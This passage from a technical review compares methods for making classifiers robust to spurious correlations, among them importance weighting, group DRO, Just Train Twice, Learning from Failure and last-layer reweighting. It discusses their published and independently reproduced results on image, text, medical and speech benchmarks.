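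Repeating an example adds no new constraint, so the solution doesn't change. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that the same limit holds for any fixed positive weights.

However, reaching this limit takes extremely long. After t steps, the parameters are

$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t)$$

where ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. Since 100e^(−z) = e^(−(z − log 100)), a weight of 100 adds roughly log 100, or 4.6, to the score of an example nearest the boundary. The rest of that score grows like log t, which is 6.9 after a thousand steps, 13.8 after a million and 27.6 after a trillion. Ignoring the other constants, the weight still raises the score by a third after a million steps. The theorem explains why weights fade, but a linear model could feel them for as long as anyone would train it.

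### Why a larger model can do worse

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* had already found that a network which fits every image gains little from a better objective. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that making a model much larger than fitting the training data requires can raise its error on minority groups, even while average error falls. The paper uses simulations and two image datasets to trace this to the relative size of the groups and to how noisy the spurious feature is.

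Its explanation is that training favours solutions that require less memorisation. A model that relies on the background has to memorise the exceptions, while a model that relies on the bird has to memorise the birds that are hard to recognise. If the background is a clean signal and exceptions are rare, relying on the background requires less memorisation. Upweighting doesn't change this, because a model needs to memorise an image only once, however many copies of it there are.

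Discarding majority images does change what the final model learns. In the linear model with the Waterbirds counts, suppose we keep only 240 of the 4,555 bias-aligned examples, to match the 240 exceptions. The spurious feature then agrees with the label half the time, and the smallest-weight solution doesn't use it. Similarly, in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, removing images of one class clearly changed the network's predictions, but weighting the loss to compensate did not change them back.

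Pham, Chan and colleagues point out in *Effect of Model Size on Worst-group Generalization* that the earlier work on model size focuses on labelled groups. Those findings may therefore not apply to ordinary training.

### When the weights keep their effect

The maximum-margin result depends on the loss function. The tail of cross-entropy shrinks exponentially as the score grows, and Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that the result fails for losses with heavier tails. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, use this to make the weights count. Above a score of β, their loss is

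$$\ell(z)=\frac{1}{\left[z-(\beta-1)\right]^{\alpha}}$$

and the limiting direction minimises the sum of w_i/z_i^α over all directions that separate the data, where w_i is now the weight of example i.

Suppose two examples with weights 1 and 100 share a fixed total margin. With α = 1, the minimum of 1/z_1 + 100/z_2 is at z_2 = 10z_1, so the upweighted example keeps ten times the other's margin however long training lasts. On an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, this loss beat weighted cross-entropy by as much as 9 points of test accuracy. Using it in the second stage of Just Train Twice would require no other changes.

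Weights also matter if the model can't fit all the data. Xu and colleagues proved that the weights change a linear model's boundary when the model can't separate the data. Similarly, a strong enough penalty prevents a large network from fitting every image, and the weights help determine which images it leaves unfitted.

The results of Sagawa and colleagues show this clearly. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy on the training data, then on the test data.

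| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100.0%, 60.0% | 100.0%, 76.9% | 99.9%, 41.1% | 100.0%, 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 35.7%, 21.3% | 97.5%, 84.6% | 40.4%, 37.8% | 93.4%, 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 7.1%, 6.7% | 74.2%, 86.0% | 14.2%, 25.0% | 85.1%, 88.3% |

On Waterbirds, the same penalty lowers ERM's test accuracy by 39 points and raises group DRO's by 8. Once the network can't fit everything, ERM stops fitting the rare groups. Strong regularisation therefore helps only if the weights are good, and it could make a bad error set more harmful. In one exception to the pattern, group DRO did 17 points better than ERM on Waterbirds even under standard training, when both fitted every image, so weights can sometimes influence a network that fits everything.

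Just Train Twice relies on this kind of regularisation. Liu and colleagues tried three pairs of learning rate and penalty strength on Waterbirds, and used validation to select the pair with the lowest learning rate (0.00001) and the strongest penalty (1). Both networks use these values, so the penalty helps to prevent depletion in the first and keeps the extra weight effective in the second.

Tuning for average accuracy may therefore hurt Just Train Twice both by emptying the error set and by weakening the effect of any extra weight that remains. Using different penalties for the two networks would separate these causes.

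### Group DRO instead of fixed weights

Even with true group labels, fixed weights aren't always the best choice. Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with sampling every true group equally often, and tuned the penalty and stopping time for each method. The table also includes Liu and colleagues' results for Just Train Twice.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
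| Equal sampling of true groups | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO with true groups | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% |

On the two image datasets, Just Train Twice is only about two points behind equal sampling with perfect group labels. Much of its gap to group DRO may therefore come from how it uses the examples rather than which ones it finds. But equal sampling's result isn't a firm upper limit for fixed weights, since SPARE did better on both datasets by sampling from inferred clusters.

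Unlike equal sampling, group DRO can reduce a group's weight once its loss is low. Sagawa and colleagues think equal sampling overemphasised the rare group on MultiNLI at the expense of the others. They also prove that if the loss is convex, some set of fixed weights gives the same solution as group DRO, but such weights may not exist for neural networks. In their counterexample with two data points, group DRO reaches a worst loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights leads to 1.0.

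The choice between group DRO, reweighting and subsampling matters more when the groups are inferred. On Waterbirds, group DRO did much better than the other two with groups inferred by XRM, but all three did about equally well with the true groups.

Subsampling discards a lot of data to balance the groups. On the reconstructed Waterbirds error set, it would split each class into selected and unselected images, then cut all four groups to the size of the smallest, the 73 selected landbirds. Only 292 of the 4,795 images would remain, and the background alone would still predict the label for 69% of them. Discarding data is more attractive when the inferred groups are accurate and the smallest is large.

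*ProME* infers two groups by splitting the training data in half according to how clearly the network's features favour the recorded class. It then penalises a classifier whose best scaling differs between the halves. After refitting the last layer with group labels, it averaged 87.0% worst-group accuracy, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same labels. Just Train Twice makes less use of group labels, needing them only for tuning.

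### Reweighting only the last layer

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) uses its weights on held-out examples to refit only the last layer, which avoids retraining the whole network. In *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) train the network with ERM on 80% of the training data until it converges. They then refit the last layer on the other 20%, with fixed example weights and a penalty for moving far from the layer's original parameters.

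On Waterbirds, one group has 73% of the images, but the weights can bring each group's share of the total weight to between 15% and 31%. The next table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. The chest X-ray task is to detect pneumonia in images from two sources, and the source is the spurious attribute.

| Dataset | ERM | Just Train Twice | AFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% (97.3%) | 86.7% (93.3%) | 90.4% (94.2%) |
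| CelebA | 47.2% (95.6%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 82.0% (91.3%) |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% (82.4%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 73.4% (81.4%) |
| CivilComments | 57.4% (92.6%) | 69.3% (91.1%) | 68.7% (89.8%) |
| Chest X-rays | 4.4% (95.3%) | 52.3% (64.2%) | 56.0% (70.1%) |

AFR did better than repetition on four of the five datasets, though by less than a point on CelebA and MultiNLI. Qiu and colleagues took the results for Just Train Twice from earlier papers, so such small differences may not mean much. The difference in running time is much clearer. AFR took 6% longer than ERM on average, while Just Train Twice took about three times as long as ERM.

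AFR also needs few group labels for tuning. On Waterbirds, it achieved nearly its full improvement with five labelled validation images. With equally few labels, deep feature reweighting, which fits the last layer to them directly, did worse than ERM.

The maximum-margin argument still applies to AFR because AFR trains a linear layer with cross-entropy. On Waterbirds, that layer has 2,048 input features and only about 959 images to fit, so it can probably separate the images perfectly. Qiu and colleagues stop training early, which should keep the weights effective. Even without the penalty for moving away from the original parameters, AFR improved on ERM at every weighting strength they tried on Waterbirds.

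Refitting the last layer can't add a feature the network never learned. Repetition retrains the whole network, so it might do better when the shortcut kept the first network from learning the real feature.

On CelebA, the difficulty is finding weights that balance the groups. The second-worst group is 14 times as large as the worst, so any weighting strong enough to help the worst group gives the second-worst too much influence. With perfectly balanced group weights, refitting the last layer reached 86%. Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to find better weights from the first model's predictions and the class labels, but it couldn't balance the groups either. They conclude that reweighting methods such as AFR and Just Train Twice are unlikely to do as well as possible on CelebA without more information.

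Correct-N-Contrast proposes changing the features directly instead of giving some images more weight. It uses the first model's predictions to choose pairs of images for contrastive training. The final model learns similar features for images with the same label but different predictions, and different features for images with different labels but the same prediction. This method reached 88.8% on CelebA but took more than six times as long as ERM.

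## How well do these methods hold up in independent tests and on other kinds of data?

Most of the results so far come from people who proposed a method and also chose the settings for its rivals. Comparisons by other teams are less favourable to Just Train Twice (JTT) and Learning from Failure (LfF). In the two broadest, JTT does about as well as ordinary training on average. Only one of the two includes LfF, and it ranks last there.

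### The same search budget for every method

Idrissi and colleagues gave every method the same 50 random trials and used group labels on the validation set to pick the best. The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over the four datasets. The third column is calculated from the drop they report when they chose by average accuracy instead, and the fourth from the drop when they allowed only a weak parameter penalty and no early stopping.

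| Method | Chosen by worst group | Chosen by average accuracy | Weak regularisation only | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 57.9% | 64.1% | 39 |
| JTT | 74.1% | 54.4% | 64.2% | 74 |
| Balanced labels | 76.2% | 63.1% | 69.7% | 39 |
| Equal sampling of true groups | 78.4% | 61.2% | 66.4% | 33 |
| True groups cut to equal size | 78.8% | 68.4% | 77.3% | 5 |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% | 70.2% | 39 |

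JTT beats ERM by 0.6 points but takes almost twice as long per epoch. It does worse than ERM when there are no group labels for validation, as it did in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

Cutting every true group to the size of the smallest leaves only 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, yet it gave the highest worst-group accuracy in the comparison, 89.1%. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either the benchmarks are too easy or reweighting methods fail to make good use of the extra data.

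However, the Waterbirds test seems to have been unfair to JTT. The selected JTT run used a learning rate of 0.001 and a penalty of 0.0001, the settings Liu and colleagues used for their ERM baseline. The search tried only one value of each for JTT, so the identification model presumably used them too. After 40 to 60 epochs at those settings, it had probably memorised nearly all the exceptions, which would explain why JTT scored almost the same as ERM.

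The search covered three learning rates, five penalties and six upweight factors. If each value was equally likely, 50 draws had only a 43% chance of including the combination that Liu and colleagues preferred, and a 17% chance if the stopping time also had to match. The result is therefore weaker evidence against JTT's mechanism, but a user with the same budget would be just as likely to miss those settings, whereas balancing the labels adds no settings to those of ERM.

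### Twelve datasets

Yang and colleagues ran a broader comparison in 2023, training over 10,000 models. They tried 16 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset, then repeated the best one with three random seeds. In their main comparison, they had no group labels for training or validation, so they chose the settings with the highest accuracy on the worst class.

JTT came tenth of the seventeen methods that could run under those conditions, with an average worst-group accuracy of 60.1%, compared with 59.9% for ERM. LfF came last with 52.9%. The top three methods, led by deep feature reweighting, scored 65.4% to 66.2%. All three train the network first and then refit its last layer on balanced data.

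The next table gives their results on the four standard benchmarks. Each cell shows worst-group accuracy without group labels, then with group labels for validation.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1%, 69.1% | 57.6%, 57.6% | 66.4%, 69.5% | 63.2%, 63.2% |
| LfF | 75.0%, 74.7% | 53.0%, 53.0% | 57.3%, 63.6% | 42.2%, 50.3% |
| JTT | 71.2%, 71.0% | 48.3%, 66.0% | 65.1%, 68.4% | 51.0%, 64.3% |
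| Class-balanced sampling | 70.0%, 70.0% | 74.1%, 82.2% | 66.8%, 67.5% | 61.0%, 68.2% |

Even with group labels for validation, JTT scores 16 points below its published result on Waterbirds and 15 below on CelebA. A likely reason is that the search tried too few hyperparameter combinations. If one combination in twenty works well, 16 random draws miss all the good ones 44% of the time, while 50 draws miss them 8% of the time.

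Yang and colleagues found that doing without group labels in the validation set lowered results by less than two points on average across all methods and datasets, as long as they selected models by worst-class accuracy. JTT was an exception, losing 18 points on CelebA and 13 on CivilComments.

They also compared selection rules by applying each one to the same training runs on six datasets and measuring how much worst-group accuracy it lost relative to the best possible choice. On average, choosing by worst-class accuracy lost 1.8 points, choosing the smallest accuracy difference between classes (essentially ClassDiff) lost 2.7, and choosing by overall accuracy lost 15.0. This supports ClassDiff as a stopping rule, although it lost 6.1 points on CelebA and varied a lot between runs.

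Methods that improve worst-group accuracy can do worse on other measures. On CelebA, with group labels for validation, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 57.6% to 66.0%, but precision on its worst class fell from 76.3% to 54.1%, so nearly half of its predictions for that class were false alarms. Yang and colleagues found this trade-off across methods and warn that it matters for medical diagnosis. LfF's predicted probabilities were also unreliable on CelebA, with an average calibration error of 27.9 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for ERM.

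### Why one method has several scores

CivilComments shows how much a published figure depends on the comparison it comes from.

| Comparison | Selection rule | ERM | JTT | Gain from JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Worst group | 57.4% | 69.3% | 11.9 points |
| Idrissi and colleagues | Worst group | 61.3% | 67.8% | 6.5 points |
| Yang and colleagues | Worst group | 63.2% | 64.3% | 1.1 points |
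| Yang and colleagues | Worst class | 63.2% | 51.0% | −12.2 points |

Li and colleagues got 77.7% with the original code, so JTT's scores on this dataset span almost 27 points.

The last two rows differ only in the selection rule, which accounts for 13 points. Other differences are harder to separate:

- **Data.** The training set has 269,038 comments in the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues and 148,304 in the one by Yang and colleagues.
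- **Groups.** A coarser version of the usual 16 groups records only whether a comment mentions any of the eight identities, which gives four groups. The worst of 16 groups will usually score lower than the worst of four, because a large group can hide a weak part.
- **Optimiser.** Idrissi and colleagues trained their text models with AdamW, while Liu and colleagues used SGD for the identification model, which could change the error set.

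Copying figures from one paper to another adds to the confusion. For Waterbirds and CelebA, Pezeshki and colleagues list figures for JTT and LfF without group labels that match the results of Yang and colleagues to the decimal, so they almost certainly come from there. The 58.9% average that makes JTT the runner-up to XRM is also the average of the four JTT results in Yang and colleagues' comparison. XRM is therefore ahead of a version of JTT run with 16 trials and worst-class selection. ERM did better than JTT in the same comparison, averaging 64.1%.

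A table of published results can also make a new method look better by omitting competing methods. *ProME* reports 78.7% on CivilComments, 6.5 points above the best earlier result in its table, but it doesn't include BAM, for which Li and colleagues reported 79.3%. That figure is also hard to interpret because their JTT score was unusually high. *ProME* does warn that its main table contains "reported rather than controlled comparisons".

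### Medical data

Four of the datasets that Yang and colleagues used are medical. In MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, the task is to detect any abnormality in a chest X-ray. CXRMultisite, another X-ray dataset, has a strong spurious correlation, and its smallest group has 574 of the 338,134 training images. In MIMICNotes, the model predicts from clinical notes whether a patient will die. The table gives worst-group accuracy without group labels.

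| Dataset | ERM | LfF | JTT | Class-balanced sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 68.6% | 62.2% | 64.9% | 67.5% |
| CheXpert | 41.7% | 13.7% | 60.4% | 74.3% |
| CXRMultisite | 50.1% | 50.1% | 57.9% | 55.0% |
| MIMICNotes | 80.4% | 84.0% | 83.8% | 82.6% |

JTT helps on three of the four datasets. On CheXpert it gains 19 points over ERM, but balancing the classes gains 33, so much of JTT's benefit there may again come from the class labels. LfF does far worse than guessing on CheXpert's worst group. On MIMIC-CXR, where the main problem is that some kinds of patient are rare, neither method helps. This fits Yang and colleagues' wider finding that existing methods improve on ERM when the data have spurious correlations or unbalanced classes, but do little for other kinds of imbalance.

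JTT's gain on CXRMultisite is fragile. Its worst-group accuracy was 57.9% when Yang and colleagues had no group labels and 50.1% when they had them. JTT doesn't train on group labels, so the labels can only have affected which settings were chosen. If the validation set has the same group proportions as the training set, its smallest group has about 34 images, which makes worst-group accuracy a noisy basis for choosing settings.

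Delzer and Bender studied this problem in a more extreme form in 2026. Their setup is relevant to JTT and LfF, although they tested neither. They compared group DRO, deep feature reweighting and three methods that use explanations of a model's decisions. Their five datasets included tissue images from two hospitals, which differed in colour because of the stains used, and images of ovarian follicles, where size was a shortcut for maturity.

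One study limited every dataset except the follicle one to 800 training and 200 validation images, which left 8 training and 2 validation images in a rare group. It concludes that model selection and tuning become unreliable with so few rare examples.

Two validation images from a rare group are too few to compare models reliably. If one model is right on 80% of the group and another on 50%, the worse model scores at least as well as the better one 44% of the time. JTT was already losing accuracy on Waterbirds with about seven validation images of waterbirds on land, so it would probably be very hard to tune with only two.

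The most consistent method in their tests, counterfactual knowledge distillation, creates new exceptions:

1. An image generator changes a training image slightly until the biased model changes its prediction.
2. A teacher, either a human expert or an unbiased model, judges whether the true class has changed.
3. If it hasn't, the generator must have changed the shortcut. The new image joins the training set with its original label.
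4. The biased model trains further on the enlarged dataset, or a new model starts from scratch.

This can work even if the original data contain no exceptions, in which case JTT would have nothing useful to upweight. However, somebody has to judge the generated images.

### Forgettable examples in language data

In language processing, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, described a similar two-stage method before either JTT or LfF appeared. They call an example forgettable if a model classifies it correctly and later gets it wrong, or never gets it right at all. Their method has three steps:

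1. Train a small model for five epochs and record after each epoch which examples it gets right.
2. Train a large pretrained model, such as BERT, on the full dataset for three epochs.
3. Train the large model for three more epochs on the forgettable examples alone, at a lower learning rate.

The simplest small model averages the word representations in each sentence, so it doesn't use word order. On MultiNLI, 63,390 of the 392,703 examples were forgettable for this model.

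The forgettable examples largely lack the negation shortcut. In the full training set, 31.5% of contradictions have a word such as "not" or "never" in the second sentence, compared with 10.4% of other pairs. Among the forgettable examples, the figures are 9.9% and 11.5%.

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues tested the result on challenge sets that other researchers had built to make particular shortcuts fail. HANS consists of sentence pairs that share most of their words, whether or not the first implies the second. "The lawyer thanked the judge" doesn't imply "the judge thanked the lawyer", but a model that relies on shared words will predict that it does. PAWS consists of question pairs that share most of their words, whether or not they are paraphrases. FEVER-Symmetric tests whether a model checks a claim against the evidence instead of judging it by its wording. XLNet is another pretrained language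 model.

| Model | HANS | PAWS | FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base size | 62.9% | 34.5% | 57.7% |
| With extra training on forgettable examples | 70.5% | 48.8% | 61.0% |
| XLNet, large size | 76.1% | 48.4% | 68.8% |
| With extra training on forgettable examples | 83.1% | 65.2% | 75.3% |

Accuracy on ordinary test data fell only slightly or improved. BERT's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 83.1% on MultiNLI and from 90.9% to 89.0% on the ordinary paraphrase test, and it rose by a point on FEVER. Extra training on the same number of random MultiNLI examples barely improved accuracy on HANS, which reached 63.6%, so the choice of examples matters.

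The larger model did better from the start and still gained about as much on HANS. Pretraining on more data can also help by itself. For images, Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy rose consistently with larger and more diverse pretraining datasets.

### A weak model finds better examples

BERT can also find its own forgettable examples, but it finds only 17,748 on MultiNLI, and training on them gave 68.9% on HANS. A random sample of the same size from the small model's forgettable examples still worked better than BERT's own set. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues suggest that small models memorise less, so their mistakes represent the exceptions better. If so, using a weaker identification model is another way to limit depletion of the error set.

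Selecting forgettable examples gave better accuracy on both MultiNLI and HANS than selecting the examples with the highest loss at the end of training, a rule closer to JTT's. Mistakes made earlier in training seem to contain information that the final loss doesn't, which is also the idea behind TAB.

Some of these gains may come from a shift in the best threshold for predicting that one sentence implies the other, rather than from better handling of sentence structure. BERT could already separate many of the HANS pairs before the extra training, but only with a very high threshold. After the extra training, the usual threshold of 0.5 worked best. Raising BERT's threshold without any extra training would be a useful baseline.

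The small model also determines which shortcut the method corrects. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues saw no improvement on three other challenge sets. One of these contains sentence pairs that a model can't solve from the second sentence alone. When they found the forgettable examples with a model that saw only the second sentence, accuracy on that set rose from 76.5% to 78.0%. But someone who chooses the small model this way must already suspect what the shortcut is.

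Knowing the shortcut in advance makes little difference to average accuracy on MultiNLI and HANS. Confidence regularisation (Utama et al., 2020), which uses a biased model built around word overlap, reached 69.1% on HANS and lost almost no accuracy on MultiNLI. Its average over the two was within 0.1 points of the forgettable-example method's.

### Recognising emotions in speech

*EMO-Debias* compares 13 methods, including LfF but not JTT, on recordings from podcasts and actors. In each model, only a small classifier is trained, on top of a large pretrained speech encoder (WavLM or XLSR).

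To create a strong imbalance, the researchers removed recordings until one gender outnumbered the other 20 to 1 for each emotion. In the podcast data, most of the angry, disgusted, neutral and happy recordings were of men, and most of the fearful, sad, surprised and contemptuous ones were of women. They kept the original proportions in the test data. The table shows the gap between men and women in how often the model detects an emotion that is present, combined over all emotions, with zero meaning no difference.

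| Data and encoder | ERM | LfF | Reweighting with gender labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podcasts, WavLM | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Podcasts, XLSR | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Actors, WavLM | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Actors, XLSR | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

*EMO-Debias* names LfF as one of the two most robust methods because it reduces bias without much loss of accuracy. But most of the reductions are tiny. LfF lowered nine of the sixteen gaps measured across four fairness measures, two datasets and two encoders, and left the other seven unchanged to two decimal places. Only three gaps fell by more than 0.01, all of them on podcasts with XLSR.

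Reweighting with gender labels narrowed the gap much more. With WavLM on podcasts, it brought the gap down to 0.08, the same as ordinary training on data with equal numbers of men and women. But the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.43 to 0.37. On the actors' recordings, it hardly changed.

LfF may have achieved so little on the podcast data because a speaker's gender only narrows eight emotions down to four, whereas colour alone identifies nearly every training digit in Colored MNIST. The biased model can't fit the majority of recordings without also learning something about emotion, so its losses are a weaker guide to which recordings go against the link between gender and emotion. Measuring the biased model's accuracy separately on each combination of gender and emotion would test this explanation.
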